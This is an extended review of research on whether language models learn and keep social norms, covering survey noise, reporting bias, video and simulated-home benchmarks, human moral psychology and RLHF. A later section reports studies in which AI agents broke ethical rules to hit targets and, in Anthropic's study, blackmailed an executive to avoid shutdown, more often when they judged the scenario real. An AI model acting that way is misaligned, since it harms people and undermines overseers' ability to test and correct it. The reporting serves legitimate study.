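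### Whether survey tests measure anything stable

Critics think many of these results depend too much on how researchers ask the questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 opinion questions and changed only the presentation. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

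GPT-4o's apparent ranking of human lives by nationality, claimed in earlier work, came from forcing it to choose. When researchers made it choose between lives in different countries, it favoured some over others, but it chose "no preference" every time they added that option.

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, shows that the way a model is prompted and its answers are selected can make it look more or less like people than it is. When a small model from the French company Mistral gave its reasons before answering and he sampled many of its answers, it differed from Americans about as much as some Western countries differ from one another. It seemed further from Americans than Iranians are when he took only its most probable answer. Even the closer match was misleading, because the model's answers to different questions correlated with one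 another quite differently from the way people's do.

Nguyen and Ahmad tested how well the results hold up to this criticism. For each model and question, they added up the variation from repeating the question and from rewording the instructions, and divided it by the variation between models. The ratio was above 1 in 42% of cases, meaning the noise was larger than the differences they were trying to measure. Changing only the tone of the instructions could move a model across the map by as much as the distance between some countries. Yet all ten models that answered enough questions to have a position were in the self-expressive half. The tests seem too noisy to show that one model is closest to the Netherlands and another to Sweden, but precise enough to show that the models lean the same way, at least in English.

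Two of the twelve models had no position because they refused some questions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, did not answer whether homosexuality or abortion was justifiable. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute the refusals to safety training, which makes models decline the questions on which cultures differ most.

Khan and colleagues asked researchers who use survey tests to register their predictions in advance and to check whether small changes affect the results. Eriksson and colleagues did both. When they repeated part of their study with a more direct question and with a scale from 0 to 100, all four models still made societies look too similar. But the exact figures changed, from 46% to 55% for Claude with the direct question, so the differences between models in the table above don't mean much. It also helps that they asked the models to predict people's ratings, because there is a fact about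 how Algerians rate bargaining in a restaurant, even if there is none about what a model values.

### Where people disagree

Country averages leave out disagreement within a country. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studies this disagreement using 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each dilemma, it compares the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that called it acceptable.

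The models matched the commenters well when nearly everyone agreed. When commenters split almost evenly, which is when someone is most likely to want advice, the GPT models' verdict shares differed from the commenters' by about 34 percentage points. This happened because even the best models often gave a case the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than the commenters did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in both groups' explanations into 60 categories. The ten most common categories accounted for 82% of the models' mentions but only 35% of the commenters'. Autonomy alone made up 22% of the models' mentions, compared with 6% of the commenters'.

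The models' training text covers English-language Reddit very well, and Russo and colleagues note that developers train extensively on this forum. So too little text about a community can't be the whole explanation. The models apparently shifted a varied set of opinions toward the most common one. Post-training might be responsible, since it shapes models to give consistent answers, but the study compared only finished models. Assigning models ages and genders drawn from the commenters didn't help, and combining several models' answers helped only a little.

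A single commenter also relies on a few favourite values, so the forum's range comes from having many commenters who differ. Someone who asks a model ten times about a quarrel with her sister may get the same view reworded each time, whereas ten friends would probably give her several views.

### Two kinds of parochialism

A woman who has never left her home town is parochial too. If someone asked her to predict norms in 90 societies, she might assume that people everywhere think as her neighbours do. Her estimates would then be the same for every society, which is worse than the models did. Eriksson and colleagues didn't give people this task, so we don't know how much better than her most people would do.

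But her knowledge is uneven in a different way. She knows her own town's norms for talking and reading newspapers, not just for kissing, because her neighbours react to all of these behaviours, whether or not anyone writes about them. The models know something about the norms of many societies, but mostly for behaviours that draw complaints of vulgarity. Her assumptions also reflect a real community, while the models' default ratings don't clearly reflect any, since they come closest to an America that differs from the one in the survey.

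The views of people in other countries can be a better guide to a country's norms than a model told to answer as someone from that country. When Khan and colleagues gave models this instruction, the models' answers were further from the country's averages than other countries' averages were. However, that study used opinion questions and older models, and Tao and colleagues had more success with similar instructions.

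If a woman moves from Algiers to Riyadh, some of her habits will be wrong there, and the people around her will give her chances to find out which. A model that advises users in both cities has learned almost nothing about how their everyday norms differ, and may give them much the same advice. People who know only their own community's norms make different mistakes depending on where they come from, but the four models in Eriksson and colleagues' study largely struggled with the same behaviours. A user in Riyadh who consulted a second model would therefore probably get little help in spotting the first one's mistakes.

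## Norms that are rarely written down

People in Riyadh have little reason to write down what they think of a man who reads his newspaper in a restaurant, because everyone they might tell already knows. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) describes the general problem of reporting bias, the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. "Murdered" was almost four times as common as "breathed".

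Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why people leave ordinary things out of what they write. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that speakers try to give as much information as their listeners need and no more, so they rarely mention that a man has two legs. People also prefer to write about what interests them. Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it had information only about famous people from that time.

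### A rule that people almost always keep

Suppose people in a city board buses a million times, waiting their turn 999,000 times and pushing in 1,000 times. If written accounts describe one in 20 cases of pushing in but only one in 100,000 orderly boardings, they will contain about 50 descriptions of pushing in and 10 of waiting. A reader who took these for a fair sample would conclude that five passengers in six push in.

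The distortion follows a simple rule:

odds of a breach in the text = odds of a breach in life × (chance that someone writes about a breach ÷ chance that someone writes about compliance)

In this example, the ratio is 1/999 × (0.05 ÷ 0.00001), or about 5. A reader who knew that people were 5,000 times as likely to write about a breach as about compliance could divide by 5,000 to recover the true rate. But the reader can't work out that number from the 60 descriptions alone.

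The norm itself is much easier to recover, because most of the 50 descriptions will be complaints, and hardly anyone complains about people who wait. Gordon and Van Durme also point out that writers reveal their expectations indirectly. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually do. Similarly, "He walked straight to the front and nobody said a word" implies that somebody should have objected.

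This stops working if people hardly ever break the norm. If someone pushed in only once per million boardings, we would expect only 0.05 descriptions of it. A reader then couldn't tell whether everyone follows the norm or no norm exists.

### Whether larger models overcome the bias

A corpus a hundred times larger would contain about five descriptions of that very rare breach, so more text can help a model discover a norm. But the misleading ratio of five breaches to one orderly boarding would stay the same.

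Older studies found that models partly overcame reporting bias. In *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), models had more trouble separating likely events from unlikely ones than recognising impossible ones. The paper attributes this to people writing a lot about unlikely events but almost never about impossible ones. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared the colours objects are given in text with the colours people say they have. On most measures, the match was worse for objects with a single typical colour, which writers have the least reason to mention.

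In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of scale on models trained on pictures and their captions. People who caption a photograph rarely mention what is to the left of what, or what is missing. In one collection of about two billion captions, an estimated 0.1% described where things were in relation to one another. Five models of different sizes, trained only on captions of this kind, scored between 26% and 31% on a test of spatial relations where guessing would score 25%. Across 32 such models, increasing the amount of data and the model size improved counting slowly and had little or no effect on the other skills. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help overall.

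People supplied the missing information much more often when asked for it. Under ordinary instructions, 2 of 100 captions mentioned something absent from the picture, compared with 52 when the researchers asked for such remarks.

However, some commercial models did well on the same tests. OpenAI's o1 scored 98% on spatial relations, though only 65% on negation. The developers haven't published their training data, so we can't tell whether scale or better data explains the results. Novels and arguments are also much longer than captions and give a reader more indirect evidence of what people take for granted. The study therefore shows that more of the same text may not fill a gap, but it doesn't show how large the gap is for norms.

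### Rules that anyone could state

Some norms stay unwritten only because nobody has had a reason to state them. The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel exposed such norms by having his students break them. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), he describes asking students to behave like lodgers in their own homes for fifteen minutes to an hour, being polite and formal and speaking only when spoken to. Most of the families were bewildered or angry. They asked whether the student was ill or had lost a job, and some called the student selfish or rude. Presumably no parent had ever told a child not to act like a lodger, but the families recognised the breach immediately.

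Garfinkel also sent students into shops to haggle over goods with fixed prices. Many were nervous, but some were surprised to find that haggling could work and planned to do it again. So people can be mistaken about their own community's unwritten norms if fear of embarrassment keeps them from testing those norms.

Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues used a less disruptive method, studying sanctions that people had already imposed. For *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), they collected 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 Reddit communities. For each community, they trained a program to tell removed comments from surviving ones, then ran it on comments removed from the other communities. A comment that most of the programs flagged had probably broken a norm shared across much of the site. The researchers grouped similar comments and read samples to identify the norms.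 Moderators in most communities removed personal attacks and racist or homophobic abuse, while other norms applied only in some communities or in a single one.

A copy of the web made after moderation contains only the comments that moderators left up. A model trained on it can learn how members of a community usually write, but gets few examples of what they aren't allowed to write. Even the removed comments are incomplete evidence of a community's norms, since they include no violations of a norm that nobody tried to break. Leibo and colleagues add in their 2024 paper that moderators rely partly on written rules and partly on common sense and their memory of earlier disputes.

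### Rules that resist being put into words

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into the fall, along a curve whose sharpness is proportional to the angle of lean divided by the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner upright.

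Conversational timing also follows norms that are rarely written down. In 2009 Tanya Stivers and colleagues measured how quickly people answered yes-or-no questions in ten languages. The average gap was about a fifth of a second, but it was close to zero in Japanese and almost half a second in Danish. People can hear reluctance in an answer that comes slightly late, though few could say how long the delay has to be. Novelists write that a character hesitated without giving the exact length of the pause.

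A model can learn from text some norms that few people can state. Few English speakers can explain why "a big red ball" sounds better than "a red big ball", yet language models get the order right because text is full of examples. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Roughly, this means having an internal structure that causes and explains a pattern of behaviour, whether or not the system can describe it.

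A model's ability to learn an unwritten norm from text seems to depend mainly on whether the text contains examples of the behaviour. A model can learn the right tone for condolences by reading letters of condolence, but those letters don't show how close to stand to the widow at the funeral. Recordings and video could supply some of that information.

### Rules that a group settles as it goes

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the British sociologist Harry Collins extended Polanyi's example of riding a bicycle to riding in traffic. He argued that a machine could balance a bicycle by following a formula, but that riding among cars also requires knowing what a driver's glance means and who usually gives way, which varies between places and changes over time. Collins calls this understanding collective tacit knowledge. It belongs to a society, and individuals keep up with it by taking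 part in that society.

The care home has norms like this too. Suppose a new resident is easily startled, so the staff gradually stop calling to each other across the lounge. Nobody proposes the change, and after the resident leaves, the staff gradually start again. A worker who joins while the resident is there can't have read about this norm, and a written account of it would soon be out of date.

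In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), Collins argued that no computer would become fluent in a human language unless it took full part in human society. Language models have since become fluent without doing so. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he acknowledges "startling improvements in language handling" but thinks the models have "no moral compass", because they state fabrications as fluently as facts. He attributes this mainly to where they get their information.

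Collins and Simon Thorne go further in *Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026), arguing that the intelligence lies in the people who wrote the text. On their view, models get better at an unfamiliar puzzle once people have written about it. This is not very convincing for puzzles, since a model can also work out an answer from the information it is given. It is more convincing for a norm that a group has only just settled, because a model can't work out by reasoning alone that the staff have stopped calling across the lounge.

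Collins's earlier work suggests that a model could still talk well about norms it has never had to keep. He had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists without doing any of their physics. In a 2006 test, he and one of the physicists answered the same technical questions, and nine others in the field tried to identify the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two picked Collins. He calls this ability interactional expertise, and accepts that people can acquire it through conversation without doing the work themselves.

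Collins learned by talking to people who could correct him, and he thinks reading is a poor substitute. He gives the example of the physicist Joseph Weber, who kept publishing claims to have detected gravitational waves long after most of his colleagues had stopped taking them seriously. Someone who knew the field only from its journals might have thought the question was still open. Similarly, a care worker who knew the job only from its handbook could think a rule mattered when everyone ignores it.

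### What novels, etiquette books and complaints supply

People write down many norms that usually go unsaid. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, the heroine makes fun of the talkative Miss Bates at a picnic. Mr Knightley later tells her this was cruel because Miss Bates is poor and others will follow Emma's example in how they treat her. A reader learns the norm and why it matters more in this case. Etiquette books explain the rules to people who don't yet know them, and strangers on internet forums discover that they disagree about what each of them thought was obvious.

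A model also doesn't need a written example of every case. GPT-4.5 estimated Americans' ratings well across 555 combinations of behaviour and situation, and people can't have written much about some of them. It must have inferred many of the answers from related cases.

But even books of manners omit what their readers already do. Norbert Elias compared such books across several centuries in *The Civilizing Process* (1939). In 1530 Erasmus had to tell boys not to wipe their noses on their clothes. Later authors dropped much advice of this kind, and Elias thought they did so because their readers had come to take it for granted. A model trained on both old and new books can still learn Erasmus's rule, but it will also learn many rules that people have since abandoned. When newer books don't mention a rule, it may be hard to tell whether people take it for granted or have abandoned it.

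People also complain about some violations more than others, which may be why the models in Eriksson and colleagues' study tracked cultural differences best for behaviour that people find vulgar. Written sources seem to make up for reporting bias best when a norm is easy to state and breaking it annoys or interests people. They help less with norms about timing and distance, and they can't help with what a group agreed last week unless its members wrote about it and the model can read their messages.

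### Norms in videos and simulated homes

If text leaves out many norms of physical life, we would expect models to struggle to judge what to do from what they see. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,853 multiple-choice questions about videos filmed from a person's own viewpoint. Models had to choose the most appropriate next action and the best justification for it. The best model got both right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Most of the models' errors came from poor judgement about norms rather than misperceiving the scene.

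Later work gives reasons to doubt the size of this gap. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NoRA*, found that people often disagreed with the answers marked as correct. In a clip of someone mowing a lawn, for example, the marked answer was about clearing up later and ignored the immediate danger from the mower. People may have scored well because they could identify the best option, even if they would have done something else. *EgoGapBench* (2026) describes a trial that added a fifth option to the questions. A Gemini model's accuracy was 32% when this option was an action visible in the video and 63% when it was an action from a different video. Some wrong answers may therefore reflect a tendency to choose whatever is in view.

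In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro plan actions in 550 simulated scenes. Each model received an ordinary goal, such as mopping a dirty floor, but was not told the relevant norm, such as putting the mop back. The models reached the goal in 67% of trials but followed the norm in only 25%. A broad reminder, such as to follow traffic rules, raised the rate of following the norm to 44%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 64%.

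The researchers also gave Gemini 3 Pro other kinds of help:

| Added to the instruction | Reached the goal | Kept the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A broad reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

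Describing a running tap or a queue of people to Gemini helped it almost as much as stating the rule, so it had apparently learned many of the norms but failed to recognize that they applied. This may be another effect of learning from text, since a writer who describes a scene has already picked out what matters in it. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) similarly found that the older GPT-4o judged norms correctly in 98.75% of cases described in words and 92.5% of those shown in pictures.

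The comparison is imperfect because Zhao and colleagues didn't check whether the retrieved norms were relevant, and some of the descriptions contained hints. One included an instruction for the model to consider whether it should enter a friend's bedroom.

They also report no human scores, and people might fail some of the tests. In one test, a model asked to eat some bread also had to wash the bowl. None of the three models did so without a reminder, but many people would probably leave the bowl until later. For crossing the road, stating the rule about crosswalks raised compliance only from 37% to 39%, so the models may have had trouble navigating the simulation. But across all the tasks, even after being told exactly what the norm was, the models broke it in more than a third of trials, and reporting bias can't explain those failures.

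## Knowing a norm and keeping it

A model that breaks a rule straight after reading it already has the information it needs to follow the rule. Some philosophers believe that answering to others gives people their motive to keep norms. If so, we might expect this failure in a learner that has only read about norms. But people whose parents and teachers corrected them for years also break norms they know, and psychologists have studied why for much longer than researchers have studied the failure in models.

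### Brain damage in infancy and in adulthood

Adults who suffer damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, often keep their intelligence but start making reckless decisions and treating people badly. They can still say what the rules are, and can even solve social problems that an experimenter describes to them, with no time pressure and nothing at stake.

In 1999 neurologists at the University of Iowa described two young adults with prefrontal damage from infancy. A vehicle had hit one of them at 15 months, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other at three months. Both had normal intelligence and grew up in stable homes with well-adjusted siblings. The woman stole, lied constantly and had hardly responded to punishment since she was three. The man ran up debts, threatened people and committed clumsy thefts, and like the woman he showed no guilt.

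Unlike patients injured as adults, these two also reasoned poorly about moral problems. They approached dilemmas mainly by asking how to avoid punishment, which is typical of ten-year-olds. The neurologists suggested that the damage had disrupted the brain's control of reward and punishment, and that children may need this control to learn social rules. Both patients could read and had years of schooling, but what they read and were told didn't make up for the loss. The damage also affected their planning and emotions, so these cases don't isolate the role of sanctions.

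*Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues, 2009) examined all seven patients in the Iowa registry who had suffered prefrontal damage by about the age of five. Six had severe social impairments and one had almost none. Two of the seven match the 1999 patients in sex, injury and age, so the study was only partly a replication. The clinician who rated the patients also knew the study's purpose.

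In a later Iowa experiment with 50 short scenarios, patients injured before the age of five were the most likely to approve of selfish acts, such as harming an annoying boss (University of Iowa, *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*, 2014). Healthy people and patients injured as adults rarely approved of such acts. The patients injured early did approve of lying to save others from physical harm. They apparently cared about other people's welfare but gave it too little weight against their own.

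The patients injured as adults are the more useful comparison for language models, because they lost the ability to keep norms but can still describe them well. However, they had kept those norms for decades before the injury, so their cases can't show what happens to someone who learned only the descriptions.

### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose symptoms include callousness, a lack of guilt and poor self-control. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. Each man answered 21 dilemmas, such as whether he would push someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people. All three groups were more willing to cause harm from a distance than with their own hands, and the groups’ answers did not differ significantly.

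The title is stronger than a study of this size can support. In 8 of the 11 dilemmas where harming one person would benefit others, the psychopathic offenders were more willing than the other groups to cause the harm. In four of these, the difference was between 20 and 40 percentage points. With only 14 psychopathic participants, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies covering 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at .16 with unusual answers to dilemmas and at .10 with less mature moral reasoning. The first correlation means that psychopathy accounts for less than 3% of the variation in people's answers.

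Standard dilemmas may hide part of the difference, because someone who would push the man may care a lot about the five people or very little about the rule against killing. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a preregistered study of 443 people, used a method that separates the two. More psychopathic participants were less sensitive to moral norms, but their sensitivity to consequences did not reliably differ. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some people for their own view of an action and others for society's view. The results suggested that psychopathic people somewhat misread society's standards and also hold different standards themselves.

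Researchers have also disagreed about whether psychopaths can tell moral rules from conventions. *Psychopaths and blame* reports that psychopaths in one small early sample tended to say that no authority could make any of the transgressions acceptable. Prisoners have an obvious reason to condemn everything, so in 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told 109 prisoners how many of the listed acts most people would consider wrong even without a rule against them. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts.

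People high in psychopathy seem to know most of what others know about right and wrong, and the differences in their judgement look too small to explain how differently they behave. They also grew up among people who blamed and punished them, so a community's sanctions evidently don't produce good conduct in a learner who doesn't much mind them.

### Ethics professors and students who eat meat

Professors of ethics have read far more moral argument than most people. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 of them, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. The questions covered voting, charity, eating meat, keeping in touch with one's mother and other matters. Ethicists held somewhat stricter views on some of these, but they did not behave significantly better than both comparison groups on any.

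The clearest gap was over meat. Sixty per cent of the ethicists said regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. But the groups did not differ significantly in whether they had eaten meat at their previous evening meal.

In an earlier draft, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), Schwitzgebel and Rust set out several possible effects of moral reflection. It might improve conduct, change nothing, lead people to adjust their principles to excuse what they already do, or lead them to moral truths that they then fail to act on. The answers about meat fit this last possibility best, because ethicists who were only excusing themselves would be unlikely to condemn eating meat when they ate it themselves. The overall results were mixed, since the ethicists' conduct matched their views more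 closely than the other groups' did on voting but less closely on charity.

Besides surveying professors about their own conduct, the researchers emailed them as students might. BioEdge (2025) reports that ethicists answered 62% of the messages and non-philosophers 58%. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of students' emails answered about 64% of these. Researchers who repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and 368 in China also found little difference in conduct between ethicists and their colleagues, although the German-speaking ethicists were more likely to be vegetarian.

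All these professors had been answering to other people since childhood, so the comparison shows only that a lot of extra reading and arguing about ethics doesn't noticeably improve people who already have ordinary moral training. It can't show what reading would do for someone without that training.

A more direct experiment had a different result. In 2020 Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published a study of 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. They assigned some students to read and discuss an article on the ethics of eating meat, and the rest an article on charitable giving. They obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 students. The share of purchases of at least $4.99 that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

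The change was modest, and some students may have eaten their burgers elsewhere. But the researchers measured purchases rather than promises, and nobody penalised students for buying meat. The students spent 50 minutes discussing the article with a teaching assistant and classmates, so a wish to look consistent may have contributed. In a later study, adding a film about factory farms to the article and discussion had no further detectable effect on students' opinions. Arguments can apparently change conduct without sanctions, at least when they can appeal to sympathy that people already have for animals.

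### Language models in a public goods game

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of the same model play 15 rounds of a game about contributing to a common project. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. Player *i* then contributed *c*ᵢ tokens. The group's contributions grew by a factor of 1.6, and its *N* members shared the total equally, so that player *i* ended this stage with

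(20 − *c*ᵢ) + 1.6 × (total contributions) ÷ *N*

If all seven players joined the same group and gave everything, each would end with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody gave anything. But each token contributed returned 1.6 ÷ 7, or about 0.23, to the player who gave it. A player who kept all 20 while the others gave all of theirs would therefore end with about 15 more tokens than by contributing everything too.

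In the group with sanctions, players could spend one token to take three from another player or to give another player one. The researchers classed a contribution of five tokens or fewer as free-riding. If each of the other six players spent one token on punishing a free-rider, the free-rider would lose 18 tokens, which would make free-riding unprofitable.

| Players | Average contribution | Free-riding | Punishments per reward |
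|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that such models struggle to cooperate, but their results are mixed. Raising o3-mini's reasoning setting from low to high increased both free-riding and the average contribution. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini on its high setting each come from a single run. All the models tested date from early 2025 or before.

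It is also hard to say which models behaved morally. Llama explained one contribution of 20 tokens by saying that it would raise the project's earnings and "by extension, my own payoff". The contribution would not raise Llama's payoff unless it led other players to give more or to reward Llama. The reasoning models may have defected partly because they calculated this correctly. In Haas and colleagues' terms, Llama's cooperation was good moral performance but is weak evidence of moral competence.

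The prompts mentioned no norm of contributing and no goal, and the researchers did not ask the models whether free-riding was wrong. The game therefore doesn't show models breaking a norm they endorse. The models may have treated it as an exercise in game theory, where keeping the tokens is the textbook answer. However, Llama and o1-mini behaved much the same when the researchers presented the game as a story, which is some evidence against this explanation.

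### What models endorse and what they do

A better test would be to ask a model about what it has just done. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) did this with 12 models working as agents in 40 scenarios. Each agent had a performance target that could tempt it to break an ethical, legal or safety rule. The rate of violations ranged from 1.3% to 71.4% of cases, with nine of the 12 models between 30% and 50%. When separately asked to evaluate the actions, the underlying models often recognised them as unethical.

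All 12 models had learned from large amounts of text, yet one of them almost never broke the rules. A model that learns norms from text therefore won't necessarily break them under pressure. Differences in post-training probably explain much of the variation in how often the models broke the rules, though the models differed in other ways too.

Another study from 2025, *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, paired questions about models' opinions and values with questions about what they would do in matching situations. The answers often conflicted. When the researchers trained models to change one kind of answer, the other kind changed little and unpredictably. The "deeds" were also written answers to hypothetical questions, so the study compares answers to two kinds of question more than it compares speech with action.

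Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. In a version that asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real, Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 7% of those where it concluded it was being tested. These models are now old, and the scenario left them few other ways to avoid the shutdown. But the difference suggests that a model's answers to an obvious ethics test can be a poor guide to how it acts elsewhere.

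### Why a model might break a norm it can state

Sometimes a model doesn't notice that a norm applies. This happened with Gemini in the simulated homes, where describing the relevant facts helped it so much that a lack of motive can't easily explain its failures. But some models described blackmail as unethical before attempting it, so they had noticed the norm.

Pressure from the task explains that case better, and it affects people too. In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students who had time to spare, 63% offered help, but only 10% of those in a great hurry did. Some were going to speak about the Good Samaritan, a parable about stopping to help a stranger, but they weren't significantly more likely to help. Hurry may have caused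 both kinds of failure, because Darley and Batson thought that some of the hurried students hadn't taken in that the man needed help, while others had noticed and felt torn.

Part of the gap may also come from comparing tests that measure different things. In Zhu and Lazar's study, models covered more of the philosophers' rubrics when listing points than when answering freely, and the difference was largest for four small models, at 25 to 33 percentage points. This was partly because some of the rubrics' criteria were too specific. When the researchers rewrote those criteria, models' scores on their free answers rose by 18 points on average. If two written tests of the same dilemmas can give such different results, an agent whose actions differ from its questionnaire answers isn't necessarily hypocritical. Researchers should first check how much each result changes when they reword the task,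 since Libert and colleagues found that rewording alone could reverse a model's choice.

The psychopathy research has the same difficulty. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* distinguishes asking people whether an action is acceptable from asking whether they would do it. Strong psychopathic traits affected only the answers to the second question. Cima and colleagues asked "Would you?", so their study may not have measured knowledge of right and wrong as directly as its title implies.

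The remaining possibility, that models have no motive to keep norms, is the hardest to test. A model that breaks a norm to reach a target may have no motive to keep the norm, or only a weaker one than its motive to reach the target. To distinguish these cases, researchers could remove the target, point out the relevant facts and ask for the action in the same format as the judgement. A model that still broke the norm would have little or no motive to keep it. The experiment on teams of agents suggests that models do have some motive, since merely appointing a safety lead improved the agents' conduct.

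None of this makes people reliable. The American bank Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees between 2011 and 2016 over accounts that staff had opened without customers' permission, often to meet sales targets. Those employees had grown up with sanctions and risked their jobs, and presumably almost all would have said that opening such accounts was wrong. In the human version of the public goods game, many players also first chose the group without sanctions, where contributions collapsed.

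People and models therefore have to be compared by degree, and researchers have hardly begun to do so. Of the agent tests described here, only the public goods game has human results to compare with the models'. A useful experiment would give office workers and models the same target, the same tempting shortcut and the same questions afterwards, and compare how often each group did what it condemned.

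## How training on human ratings differs from community sanction

Someone could object that developers already sanction language models. After pretraining, people compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people preferred. Ratings express people's approval or disapproval, so they count as sanctions. If a care worker can learn to leave an armchair alone from her colleagues going quiet, a model could presumably learn tact from raters choosing the more tactful answers.

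Models do receive many sanctions, as the objection says. But a rating changes a model very differently from the way a disapproving silence changes a care worker, and the rater usually has a different stake in the matter from the person who stays silent.

### From paired answers to a changed model

The standard method of training on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Suppose a man asks a model whether he was wrong to back out of helping his brother move house on the morning of the move. The model writes two answers. Answer A tells him that his brother was relying on him and that he should apologise. Answer B tells him that he needed the rest and did nothing wrong. A rater reads both and picks the one she thinks is better.

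People can't rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers B to A is

*P*(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(B) − *r*(A)]))

If the scores are equal, the probability that a rater chooses B is 50%. If B scores 2 and A scores 0.5, it is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82%. Developers adjust the reward model to minimise the average of −log *P* for the choices that raters made, so a difference of about 1.5 is the best fit when 82 out of 100 raters choose B. The formula is a special case of Boltzmann rationality, a theory of choice which assumes that people usually choose what is worth most to them but sometimes make mistakes (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*).

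Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. If they did only this, the model might drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and maximise the average of

*r*(*y*) − *λ* · log[*p*new(*y*) / *p*old(*y*)]

Here *y* is an answer, *p*old and *p*new are the probabilities that the original and adjusted models give it, and *λ* sets the penalty's strength. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to *p*old(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*λ*).

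Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, and the original model gave A 60% of the time and B 40%. If *λ* is 1, the odds of B become (0.4/0.6) × exp(1.5), or about 3 to 1, so the model gives B 75% of the time. If *λ* is 0.3, the odds become (0.4/0.6) × exp(5), and the model gives B 99% of the time. It would then tell the man to apologise in only about 1 conversation in 100, although 18 of 100 raters thought he should.

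This may partly explain why the models in Russo and colleagues' study gave nearly the same verdict every time on dilemmas that split a Reddit forum. To confirm this, researchers would have to compare the same models before and after RLHF.

### Who works out what the rating meant

When the lounge falls silent, the care worker has to notice the silence and connect it with the chair. A language model trained with RLHF does neither, because the rating never appears in the text it reads. Instead, an algorithm changes the model's internal numbers, which makes some answers more likely. A single choice between two answers also doesn't show whether the rater disliked the rejected answer's advice, tone or length, but the reward model can separate these factors statistically over thousands of choices.

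So the training process does the detecting and attributing that normative competence requires. The language model acquires new habits, but it may not have practiced finding out what a new group disapproves of.

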